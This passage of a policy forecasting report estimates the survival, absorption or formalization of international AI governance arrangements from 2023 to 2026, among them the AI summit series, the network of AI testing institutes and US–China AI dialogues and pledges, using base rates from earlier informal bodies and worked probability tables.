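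The choice of cases matters just as much. The Soviet Union also stopped nuclear testing on its own in August 1985 and resumed in February 1987 because the United States had not joined. Adding that case would lower the median to about five years. Also adding the reported six-month understanding after New START, and treating it as over, would lower the median to about three years. Governments may have made and broken other promises that are now forgotten, which would make the true median shorter still. The export-control list has a similar bias toward groups that lasted long enough to become well known.

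The formula for combining classes gives more cautious figures. If the large class is all informal bodies, and 10 percent of them end within ten years, then a restraint pledge has a 20 percent chance of ending within ten years when the large class's weight, w, is 20, and a 35 percent chance when w is 5. For an export-control group, the same weights give 8 and 5 percent. A low weight seems right for pledges because they last only if rivals keep giving something up, whereas many informal bodies can survive just by meeting. A forecaster could defend any figure from about 20 to 60 percent for a pledge.

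### Which class fits AI restraint

A promise between the United States and China to limit the most powerful AI systems would resemble the restraint pledges in the most important respect, since each side would give up something with commercial and military value and would gain more from cheating if the other kept its word. The proposals to pace AI development ask governments to accept the risk that a rival will cheat. An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists would be closer to an export-control group, because the restriction would fall mainly on outsiders and the members would share an interest in enforcing it.

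One objection is that an AI pledge would be harder to verify than a nuclear test moratorium. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but a data center looks the same from outside whether or not it is training a model. Inspectors could track advanced chips and electricity use, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. An AI pledge therefore looks more like the cyber pledge than the test moratoria, which suggests it would not last long.

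The five cases give that reasoning only mixed support. The first test moratorium was the shortest-lived of the five, even though it covered explosions that were mostly easy to detect. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no inspections, yet parts of them have lasted 35 years.

Visibility may matter less than how much each side wanted what it gave up. By 1992 the United States had conducted over half of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in history and had less to learn from another. In 1991 the US and Soviet governments both worried that short-range warheads would go missing as the Soviet Union broke up. Neither condition holds for advanced AI, which governments and companies want more every year. But this explanation was formed with the outcomes already known, so forecasters should test it on other cases before giving it much weight.

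A second difference is that private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the weapons in the nuclear pledges and could stop testing by giving an order. A government would have to bind AI companies by law or persuade them, and a company could break the promise without its government knowing. Export-control groups have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because they too depend on national laws that private companies must follow. Companies that want a common rule could also keep a pledge alive after a government loses interest. The role of private companies therefore makes the restraint pledges a less exact match for an AI pledge, but it doesn't clearly show whether an AI pledge would last longer or shorter.

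AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. A limit on missile launchers still meant much the same thing after seven years, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model could be out of date in two. Wassenaar's members try to keep up by revising their lists every year, but since 2022 one member has been able to block the revisions that matter most. An AI pledge with a fixed threshold that can be changed only by consensus could remain in force, with every party complying, after it had stopped restraining anyone. A forecaster should ask whether the parties will update the threshold by a given date, as well as whether they will comply with it.

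## What has happened to AI arrangements since 2023

Since 2023 governments have held summits, set up a network of testing institutes and a US–China dialogue, and agreed on several non-binding texts. Most of these arrangements are still going, but several have changed their name or purpose. No government has publicly promised a rival that it will limit the power of its AI systems.

### The summit series

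Britain called the Bletchley Park meeting the AI Safety Summit. Each later host chose a new name: the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Date | Endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers' statement) | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
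| Paris | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organizations | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva | June 2027 | Not yet held | – | – |

The United States and China have each declined one text and endorsed a later one. China took part in the ministers' session in Seoul but didn't sign. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that China and India accepted. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the British government said the text offered too little on global governance and national security. The United States endorsed another text a year later, so a forecaster who had recorded the Paris refusal as an American exit would have had to reverse that.

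The New Delhi declaration has three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley Declaration, but it covers a broader subject and is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI rather than addressing its dangers. It is easier for governments to sign because it requires little of them. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much cooperation on safety remains.

In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals before the Paris summit for thresholds, meaning the level of capability at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. The meetings continued, but the most precise commitment governments had made at them lapsed after about nine months. A more durable result of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which published full editions in January 2025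 and February 2026.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on it (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). In early December, India and Switzerland were exploring closer cooperation on AI ahead of the meeting, including on data governance and access to computing power (Free Press Journal, *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*, 2026). The fifth summit is very likely to happen, since it already has a date, a budget and an organizer.

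The gaps between summits have grown from about 7 months to 9, then 12, and now 16. Interest may be fading, or the series may be settling into a slower pace after a hurried start. Every calendar year since 2023 has had a summit, and 2027 should too.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

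METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so 60 percent of the 20 signatories had kept the part of the promise that is easiest to check. That share is close to the proportion of full marks in the G7 and G20 compliance reports. The signatories missing from METR's list included IBM, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.

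It is much harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, and a company can loosen its framework without withdrawing from the commitments.

### The network of institutes

Britain founded the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. A year later, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair.

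The British and American AI safety institutes and the international network of such institutes all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

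No member has left the network. The British announcement lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists the same ten after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. By then the network had finished its first guidance document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, compare results and draw out what a model can do. The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

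In Gray's framework, the network has changed rather than stagnated or declined. Its work is now narrower and more technical. The members agree on how to measure a model's abilities, and each government decides what to do about the results. That may make the network easier to keep going, since governments that disagree about regulation can still want comparable tests.

The American member is the main source of doubt. It still takes part, judging by a notice from NIST, the US standards agency it belongs to, titled *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But in May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organizations and gave it a wider brief that includes promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Euronews reported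 in *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) that by November the center had no leader and was moving closer to the White House.

The British institute is stronger but depends on voluntary help from companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it cannot legally require a company to share a model and that its access has been under threat. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a separate partnership between their institutes, which will share information on risks and look at coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). If more of the serious work moves into two-country deals like this one, the network could become less important even if it keeps meeting.

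### The G7 code and the Global Partnership on AI

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and that October published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. At first nobody checked who followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which companies describe how they identify and manage risks. The OECD published the first 20 responses that year. More than 50 countries have joined a Friends Group that supports the process.

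The reporting framework is a small step up in delegation, as Abbott and colleagues use the term, because an outside organization now collects and publishes the answers. It adds no legal obligation, and companies choose whether to answer. Repeat reports from the companies in the first round would be the sign that the framework is still active.

The Global Partnership on AI is the only arrangement here that has clearly ended as a separate body. Canada and France led its creation in June 2020, and it grew from 15 members to 29. Its experts worked on practical projects in areas such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024, the members agreed to merge with the OECD's AI program, creating a partnership of 44 countries. The new partnership kept the old name, so a researcher who searched only for the name would miss that the original body had been absorbed. The OECD had hosted the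 group's secretariat from the start, which probably made the merger easy.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two.

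The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke there for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which was evidently still active six months after President Trump ordered the United States to leave it and other informal bodies. The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York in 2027 under the founding resolution.

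The UN bodies have a formal organization behind them, so they are less exposed than the summits to a host losing interest. They also compete with the summits, and with China's own partnerships, for governments' attention. In 2027 governments will have both a summit in Geneva and a Dialogue in New York. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

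The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, produced the main binding text. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the European Union, Britain and the United States. It requires governments to ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security, and governments can choose how to apply it to private companies. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and was still not in force at the end of 2025.

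The Council of Europe's convention did not grow out of any of the informal arrangements, so a forecaster should not count it as a case of one hardening into a treaty. The Council began preparing it before the Bletchley summit, and it deals mainly with rights, whereas the early summits dealt with severe risks from the most capable models. It is still a useful comparison, because it shows that a treaty signed by major powers can have no legal effect for its first year or more. An informal network founded two months later was already holding meetings during that time.

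### Military declarations

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

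This is the clearest fall in support for any of the AI arrangements, but a count of meetings would not show it. The texts had become more specific, so some earlier signatories may have declined because signing would commit them to more. General American reluctance about AI agreements is another likely reason.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. In it, the United States asks governments to test military AI, train the people who use it and keep senior officials responsible for the most consequential systems. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The endorsing countries held a full meeting in Maryland in March 2024, when the Biden administration was still promoting the declaration. It remains in place, but the United States has since shifted its attention to other priorities.

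The United States and China have come closest to a restraint pledge. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise has no inspections or reporting. It probably requires little sacrifice from either side, because neither is known to want AI to make that decision.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the account is one official's summary in an interview. "Major" and "involved" would both need definitions before anyone could tell whether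 a government had broken the promise, because even a person who approves targets in bulk on a machine's advice is involved in some sense.

### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI twice. Biden and Xi agreed on a dialogue in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 (Fudan University). The meeting went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames the mismatch between the delegations, and recommends keeping export controls out of the talks.

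Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). It began in September as part of trade talks in New York. The American side proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

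The US and Chinese announcements differ in small ways that matter for writing forecast questions. The White House promised a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised an "AI Dialogue", with another exchange "in November 2026" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

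On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, the next round was still due, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days after that. Whether their conversation counts as a round of the dialogue depends on the wording of the forecasting question.

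Whether the US-China AI talks count as one body or two depends on the rule for changed names. China's commerce ministry called the September talks the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), which suggests two bodies, the earlier of which ended after a single meeting. Under Vabulas and Snidal's test for renamed bodies, they are one body that was dormant for 28 months. Counting them as one is better for forecasting because it records what happened to the cooperation. But it also hides a failure, since the only thing the later talks could build on from the earlier dialogue was a lesson about whom to send.

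### Proposals to pace AI development

Several proposals from 2026 would go much further than any existing arrangement. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

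Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline of legislation for the companies with the most advanced models. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

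The letter is an appeal for international action, and the November outline is a plan for national law. Neither is an arrangement between states, so a forecaster should not count how long either has lasted as survival time. Survival data cannot show whether governments will create such an arrangement, which is the relevant question.

The American response has been mostly hostile. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written in September that dialogue with China "cannot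 be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

The September agreement with China came after weeks of public calls for stricter rules, so the calls may have helped produce it. The governments agreed to warn each other about incidents and to talk about risks, but the agreement does nothing to slow development. Bessent continues to argue that American companies must keep their lead.

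### How each arrangement stands in December 2026

The table uses the outcomes defined earlier. For pledges, "continuing" means that the text still stands and somebody has recently acted on it.

| Arrangement | Began | Evidence for the coding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | November 2023 | Four summits held, a fifth scheduled for June 2027 | Continuing, with a wider purpose |
| Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds | May 2024 | No thresholds in the Paris statement | Dormant |
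| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks | Continuing, partly kept |
| Network of AI institutes | November 2024 | Meeting and first guidance in July 2026 | Continuing, renamed |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | 20 company reports published in 2025 | Continuing |
| Global Partnership on AI | June 2020 | Merger agreed in July 2024 | Absorbed by the OECD |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | First Dialogue in July 2026 | Continuing |
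| REAIM military summits | February 2023 | Third summit in February 2026 | Continuing, with less support |
| US declaration on military AI | February 2023 | Full meeting in March 2024 | Probably dormant |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Broader understanding in November 2026 | Continuing |
| US–China AI dialogue | May 2024 | New talks in September 2026 | Continuing after dormancy |
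| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Opened for signature as a treaty | Binding form from the start, so not coded |

No arrangement in the table has hardened or died, but the record is too short to estimate death rates with much precision. Five of the arrangements are informal bodies: the summits, the network, the Global Partnership, REAIM and the US–China dialogue. Together they had about 16 years of exposure by December 2026. At the 0.7 percent yearly death rate in the worked example, we would expect about 0.1 deaths in that time. Even at 5 percent a year, there would be a 46 percent chance of no deaths. Statistically, the record rules out only rates above about 19 percent a year.

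Three years is long enough to learn about changes in an arrangement's purpose and support, which can happen sooner than its end. The summits and the institutes' network both moved away from safety as their stated purpose within about two years of their first meeting, and support for the military texts fell by about two-fifths between the second summit and the third. Forecasters of AI arrangements over the next few years have more evidence about such changes than about endings.

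## Worked forecasts for AI arrangements

Forecasters can turn the yearly rates and predictors into probabilities for a particular AI arrangement in seven steps:

1. Write a question with a date, sources and a rule for every outcome.
2. Choose two or three reference classes before looking at how their cases ended.
3. Take a yearly rate for each outcome from each class and average the rates, giving more weight to the class with more evidence.
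4. Raise or lower the rates for predictors that the classes do not already reflect.
5. Combine the adjusted rates with the formula for competing outcomes.
6. Check that the probabilities, including the chance that nothing happens, add up to one.
7. List the events that would change the estimate.

The same question works for the summit series and the network of institutes: what will have become of it by 31 December 2031? The forecaster should check the answer two years later, because datasets date a silent ending to the last meeting and nobody can recognise the silence at once. The answer is the first of these outcomes that applies:

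- *Hardened*: it has a permanent secretariat, or a treaty that founds or governs it.
- *Absorbed*: another institution has taken over its work and includes most of its members.
- *Dead*: its members have announced its end, or it holds no meeting in 2032 or 2033 and no government has agreed to organize one.
- *Dormant*: it holds no meeting in those two years, but a government is still due to organize one.
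- *Still informal*: none of the above.

### The AI summit series

The forecasts use two reference classes. The rates for death and hardening come from the informal bodies in IIGO 2.0. The rate for absorption comes from Debre and Dijkstra's sample of formal organizations, in which 25 were replaced or integrated over 4,829 organization-years, or about 0.5 percent a year. Nobody has measured how often informal bodies fall dormant for a couple of years, so the 1 percent used below is a guess that assumes they fall dormant as often as they die.

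The third class is the five informal AI bodies, with 16 years of exposure between them. One was absorbed (the Global Partnership on AI) and one fell dormant (the US–China dialogue). The formula for combining a small class with a large one also works with years instead of cases. Here the older data count as 100 years:

> Combined rate = (events among AI bodies + 100 × older rate) / (16 + 100)

| Outcome | Older rate | AI events | Combined yearly rate |
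|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0% | 0 | (0 + 1.0) / 116 = 0.9% |
| Hardening | 1.3% | 0 | (0 + 1.3) / 116 = 1.1% |
| Absorption | 0.5% | 1 | (1 + 0.5) / 116 = 1.3% |
| Dormancy | 1.0% | 1 | (1 + 1.0) / 116 = 1.7% |

The next step is to adjust these rates for what is known about the summits.

| Outcome | Adjustment | Adjusted rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | × 2 for youth, × 0.7 for a large global membership | 1.3% | Conflicting evidence on youth; evidence on membership from formal organizations |
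| Hardening | × 0.5 for American opposition | 0.6% | Judgment |
| Absorption | × 2 for overlap with the UN | 2.6% | Mostly judgment |
| Dormancy | × 1.5 for lengthening gaps between summits | 2.6% | Judgment |

Only the membership adjustment has fairly solid evidence behind it, and even that evidence comes from organizations with treaties. The wartime figures would justify a larger reduction than 0.7, but the summits have no fixed membership, and governments can skip them without having to withdraw from anything.

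The case for halving the hardening rate is that Trump opposes global AI rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Those governments could open a small secretariat without the United States, so the rate should not fall to zero.

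Absorption gets a higher rate because the summits and the UN's Global Dialogue are starting to overlap. La Télé reports that Switzerland wants its 2027 summit to stress participation in AI by all countries, including developing ones, which is also the UN's strongest claim to run such meetings. Dijkstra and colleagues also found that governments tend to keep part of what they close.

The adjusted rates add up to 7.1 percent a year. Over five years the chance that at least one of these things happens is 1 − e^(−0.355), or 29.9 percent. Each outcome gets its share:

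- Death: 29.9 × 1.3 / 7.1 = 5 percent
- Hardening: 29.9 × 0.6 / 7.1 = 3 percent
- Absorption: 29.9 × 2.6 / 7.1 = 11 percent
- Dormancy: 29.9 × 2.6 / 7.1 = 11 percent
- Still informal: 100 − 29.9 = 70 percent

These figures add up to 100. The figure for dormancy is probably a little high because it includes the chance that a series pauses in 2029 and resumes in 2031, which would count as still informal under the terms of the question.

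The Geneva summit in June 2027 will hardly change the forecast if it goes ahead, because everyone expects it to. Whether a government has agreed by December 2027 to host the next summit will be more informative. Suppose the chance of having no host by then is 80 percent if the series is going to die or fall dormant, and 15 percent if it isn't. The forecast gives death and dormancy a combined probability of 16 percent. If there is no host, that probability would rise to (0.16 × 0.8) / (0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.15), or about 50 percent. An announcement that the 2028 summit and the UN Dialogue will share a venue and an agenda should instead raise the estimate for absorption.

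### The network of AI safety institutes

The network is smaller and more technical than the summits, and its members are agencies. Roger's list would be the natural reference class, but its published totals don't give a usable death rate, so the informal bodies in IIGO 2.0 are the next best choice. A useful second class is formal organizations with fewer than ten members. Between 1968 and 1978, 15 percent of them ended, or 1.6 percent a year. If 46 percent of those that ended had successors, as on the full list of 561, the yearly rates are about 0.9 percent for death and 0.8 percent for absorption.

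The death rate is almost the same as for informal bodies, so the starting rates for death, hardening and dormancy can be the same as for the summits. The starting rate for absorption is slightly higher, at (1 + 0.8) / 116, or 1.6 percent.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Adjustment | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.9% | × 2 for youth | 1.8% |
| Hardening | 1.1% | None | 1.1% |
| Absorption | 1.6% | × 1.5 for overlap with the OECD | 2.4% |
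| Dormancy | 1.7% | None | 1.7% |

The network's technical subject would normally lower its death rate, but governments disagree about the purpose of testing AI, and the American center has lost its leader. Leaving the rate unchanged is safer than guessing which effect is larger. The OECD, to which most of the network's members belong, has already absorbed one AI partnership.

The probability of dormancy needs no increase because the network's work doesn't depend on one enthusiastic member. The AI Security Institute, which is Britain's member and coordinates the network, lists recent papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on how to test whole AI systems, what evaluators should disclose and what to do first when money is short.

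The rates total 7.0 percent a year, so the chance of some change within five years is 1 − e^(−0.35), or 29.5 percent. Dividing that 29.5 percent in the same way gives the right-hand column.

| Outcome by the end of 2031 | Summit series | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 70% | 70% |
| Hardened | 3% | 5% |
| Absorbed | 11% | 10% |
| Dormant | 11% | 7% |
| Dead | 5% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

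If the network does become more formal, it will probably gain a small secretariat rather than a treaty, since agencies of this kind tend to dislike treaties. The "still informal" outcome includes many disappointing possibilities, such as a network that meets once a year to approve a glossary.

If only the United States left, the numbers should barely change. If three or four of the ten members left, the evidence from formal organizations would justify tripling the death rate to 5.4 percent. That would raise the total rate to 10.6 percent and the chance of death over five years from 8 to 21 percent. Publication of the planned guidance on AI agents would be a good sign, especially if American staff helped write it.

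### How much the assumptions matter

A small change in the yearly death rate makes a large difference to a five-year forecast. The table leaves out outcomes other than death.

| Yearly death rate | Reason for using it | Chance of death in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Halved for favorable features | 2% |
| 1% | Starting rate | 5% |
| 2% | Doubled for youth | 10% |
| 3% | Doubled for youth, then raised by half for a security mandate | 14% |
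| 8% | Doubled three times, for youth, a security mandate and a small membership | 33% |

The last row shows an easy mistake. The three features partly measure the same weakness, because small security pacts are often young when they end, even though each doubling looks defensible alone. Limiting the combined adjustment to a doubling would also rule out the 14 percent, unless the forecaster has a particular reason to think an arrangement is fragile.

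For the summit series, the most important assumption turns out to be how much weight the AI bodies' own short record deserves.

| Assumption | Chance that the summits are still informal |
|---|---|
| Older data only, no adjustments | 83% |
| AI record added, no adjustments | 78% |
| AI record added, with adjustments (the forecast above) | 70% |
| Same adjustments, but older data count as only 20 years | 54% |

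The result in the last row depends mostly on two events, one merger and one pause. That seems like too little evidence, but someone who believes AI diplomacy has little in common with other diplomacy would choose that row. A reader who dislikes all the judgments in the forecast can use the 78 percent figure and lose little.

### A US–China pledge to limit frontier AI

According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. This forecast applies only if they announce a non-binding promise there not to train AI systems above a stated level of computing power. Would both governments still be observing it on 31 December 2031?

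The pledge counts as ended if either government renounces it, or publicly accuses the other of breaking it and maintains the accusation for six months. Forecasters could judge this from the same kinds of sources as a question on Mantic about whether the United States and China will publish a joint AI safety benchmark. That question relies on both governments' official websites and, in a dispute, on reports from at least two major news agencies. The accompanying forecast also distinguishes a signed document from vague language about safety, which is much more likely.

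Two of the five best-known restraint pledges ended within five years. The large class consists of other informal arrangements, and the result depends on which ones a forecaster includes. Each line below gives the large class the same weight as five cases.

| Cases used | Calculation | Chance of ending |
|---|---|---|
| Five pledges, with informal bodies (5% die in five years) | (2 + 5 × 0.05) / 10 | 23% |
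| The same, plus the 1985 Soviet test moratorium and the reported understanding after New START | (4 + 5 × 0.05) / 12 | 35% |
| Five pledges, with the Johannesburg partnerships (64% not doing what they promised) | (2 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 | 52% |

The average is 37 percent. The published hazard ratios describe organizations and don't apply here, so any further adjustment is a matter of judgment. The temptation to cheat would be strong. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. But two governments that managed to agree on a limit may have chosen one that neither expected to reach soon.

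A 40 percent forecast that the pledge ends leans slightly toward the first consideration. The chance that a treaty replaces the pledge is perhaps 3 percent, because informal bodies rarely gain one. That leaves a 57 percent chance that the pledge still stands. Any forecast from 20 to 60 percent for an ending would be defensible.

The rule for accusations affects this forecast more than most facts about AI would. China denies breaking the 2015 cyber pledge. If a denied accusation didn't count, only one of the five pledges would have ended within five years, and the figure in the table's first line would fall from 23 to 13 percent.

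Arrangements for exchanging data or inspecting chips would be a reason to lower the estimate, as would evidence that the governments can handle a dispute quietly. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Successful use of the channel by both sides would be stronger evidence than the announcement.

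### Slow treaties and fast technology

Vabulas and Snidal found that full formalization took over 20 years on average. The summit series will be only eight years old at the end of 2031. Many AI forecasters are worried about the next two or three years, and at 0.6 percent a year, the chance that the summits are formalized by the end of 2028 is about 1 percent. If the important decisions come that soon, governments will probably have to make them through the informal arrangements they already have.

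A crisis can greatly shorten the wait for a treaty, as Chernobyl did for the convention on nuclear accidents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed their partial test ban about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

Other crises produced much less. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed stronger binding rules on reactor safety, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 appeared.

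Governments agreed to the Chernobyl convention quickly, partly because it required little more than telling their neighbours about an accident. By that standard, an AI disaster could plausibly turn the US–China incident channel into a binding duty to report accidents within a year. But a binding limit on training powerful models would require governments to give up much more, and a disaster would make some of them want better AI for defence.

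A forecaster can include a crisis as a scenario. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI disaster by 2031 that governments can't ignore, and that such a disaster would give the summits a 25 percent chance of hardening into a treaty. If the chance without a disaster is the ordinary 3 percent, the total is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 3, or about 7 percent. Both disaster figures are invented for the example. The disaster scenario contributes about two-thirds of the total, so anyone who expects a treaty soon should state how likely they think a disaster is.

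### Forecasts that others have published

There appear to be no public forecasts of how long the summits or the institutes' network will last. Forecasters have mostly asked whether the United States and China will agree on something new. The closest question found from an expert panel is about national action. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered when a major government will restrict a model's release.

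Two public platforms come closer. Metaculus combines people's predictions of events, and Mantic shows a copy of a thinly traded prediction market. The last column gives each forecast as a constant yearly chance, calculated as −ln(1 − p) / years, where p is the forecast probability.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | 3.8% |
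| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development before 2030 | 26% | August 2025 | 6.8% |
| US and China are parties to such a treaty before 2030 | 19% | July 2025 | 4.7% |
| International moratorium on frontier AI before 2034 | 23% | March 2026 | 3.4% |

The first three rows are from Metaculus. The second comes from *Forecasting AI Futures* and the third from *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). The fourth is the market that Mantic copied. Its rules require serious enforcement, so 23 percent looks high.

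Informal bodies gain a treaty at roughly 0.5 percent a year, so the treaty forecasts are about nine to fourteen times the base rate. Some of that gap is justified, because the base rate describes a single body, while a treaty could come out of any forum, including one that doesn't exist yet. But both rivals would have to join the treaty, which should make it less likely. The forecasts also predate Trump's statements in Shenzhen. A probability near 5 percent for a treaty before 2030 seems more reasonable than the forecasts of 19 or 26 percent.

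In Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, 19 forecasters gave a 35 percent chance in January 2025 that such a treaty would be signed before 2030. By August, the forecast had fallen to 26 percent. If the yearly chance of a signature had stayed constant, the shorter time left would have lowered the forecast only to about 32 percent.

The conditional forecast of a pledge assumes that the two governments agree on a limit, and the first row gives a 9 percent chance that they do so before 2029. If the limit then has a 60 percent chance of surviving through 2031 as a pledge or a treaty, the chance that they agree on a limit and it survives is about 5 percent.

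### The objection that AI has no precedent

These forecasts are about governments, which decide whether to send a minister to an international meeting for much the same reasons as they did before AI. Past arrangements can therefore inform the forecasts even if, as some people will reasonably object, no earlier technology resembles AI.

Decent evidence indicates that people forecast better when they use comparable cases. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When experts listed similar past conflicts and rated their similarity, and an administrator derived forecasts from the closest matches, 46 percent were right.

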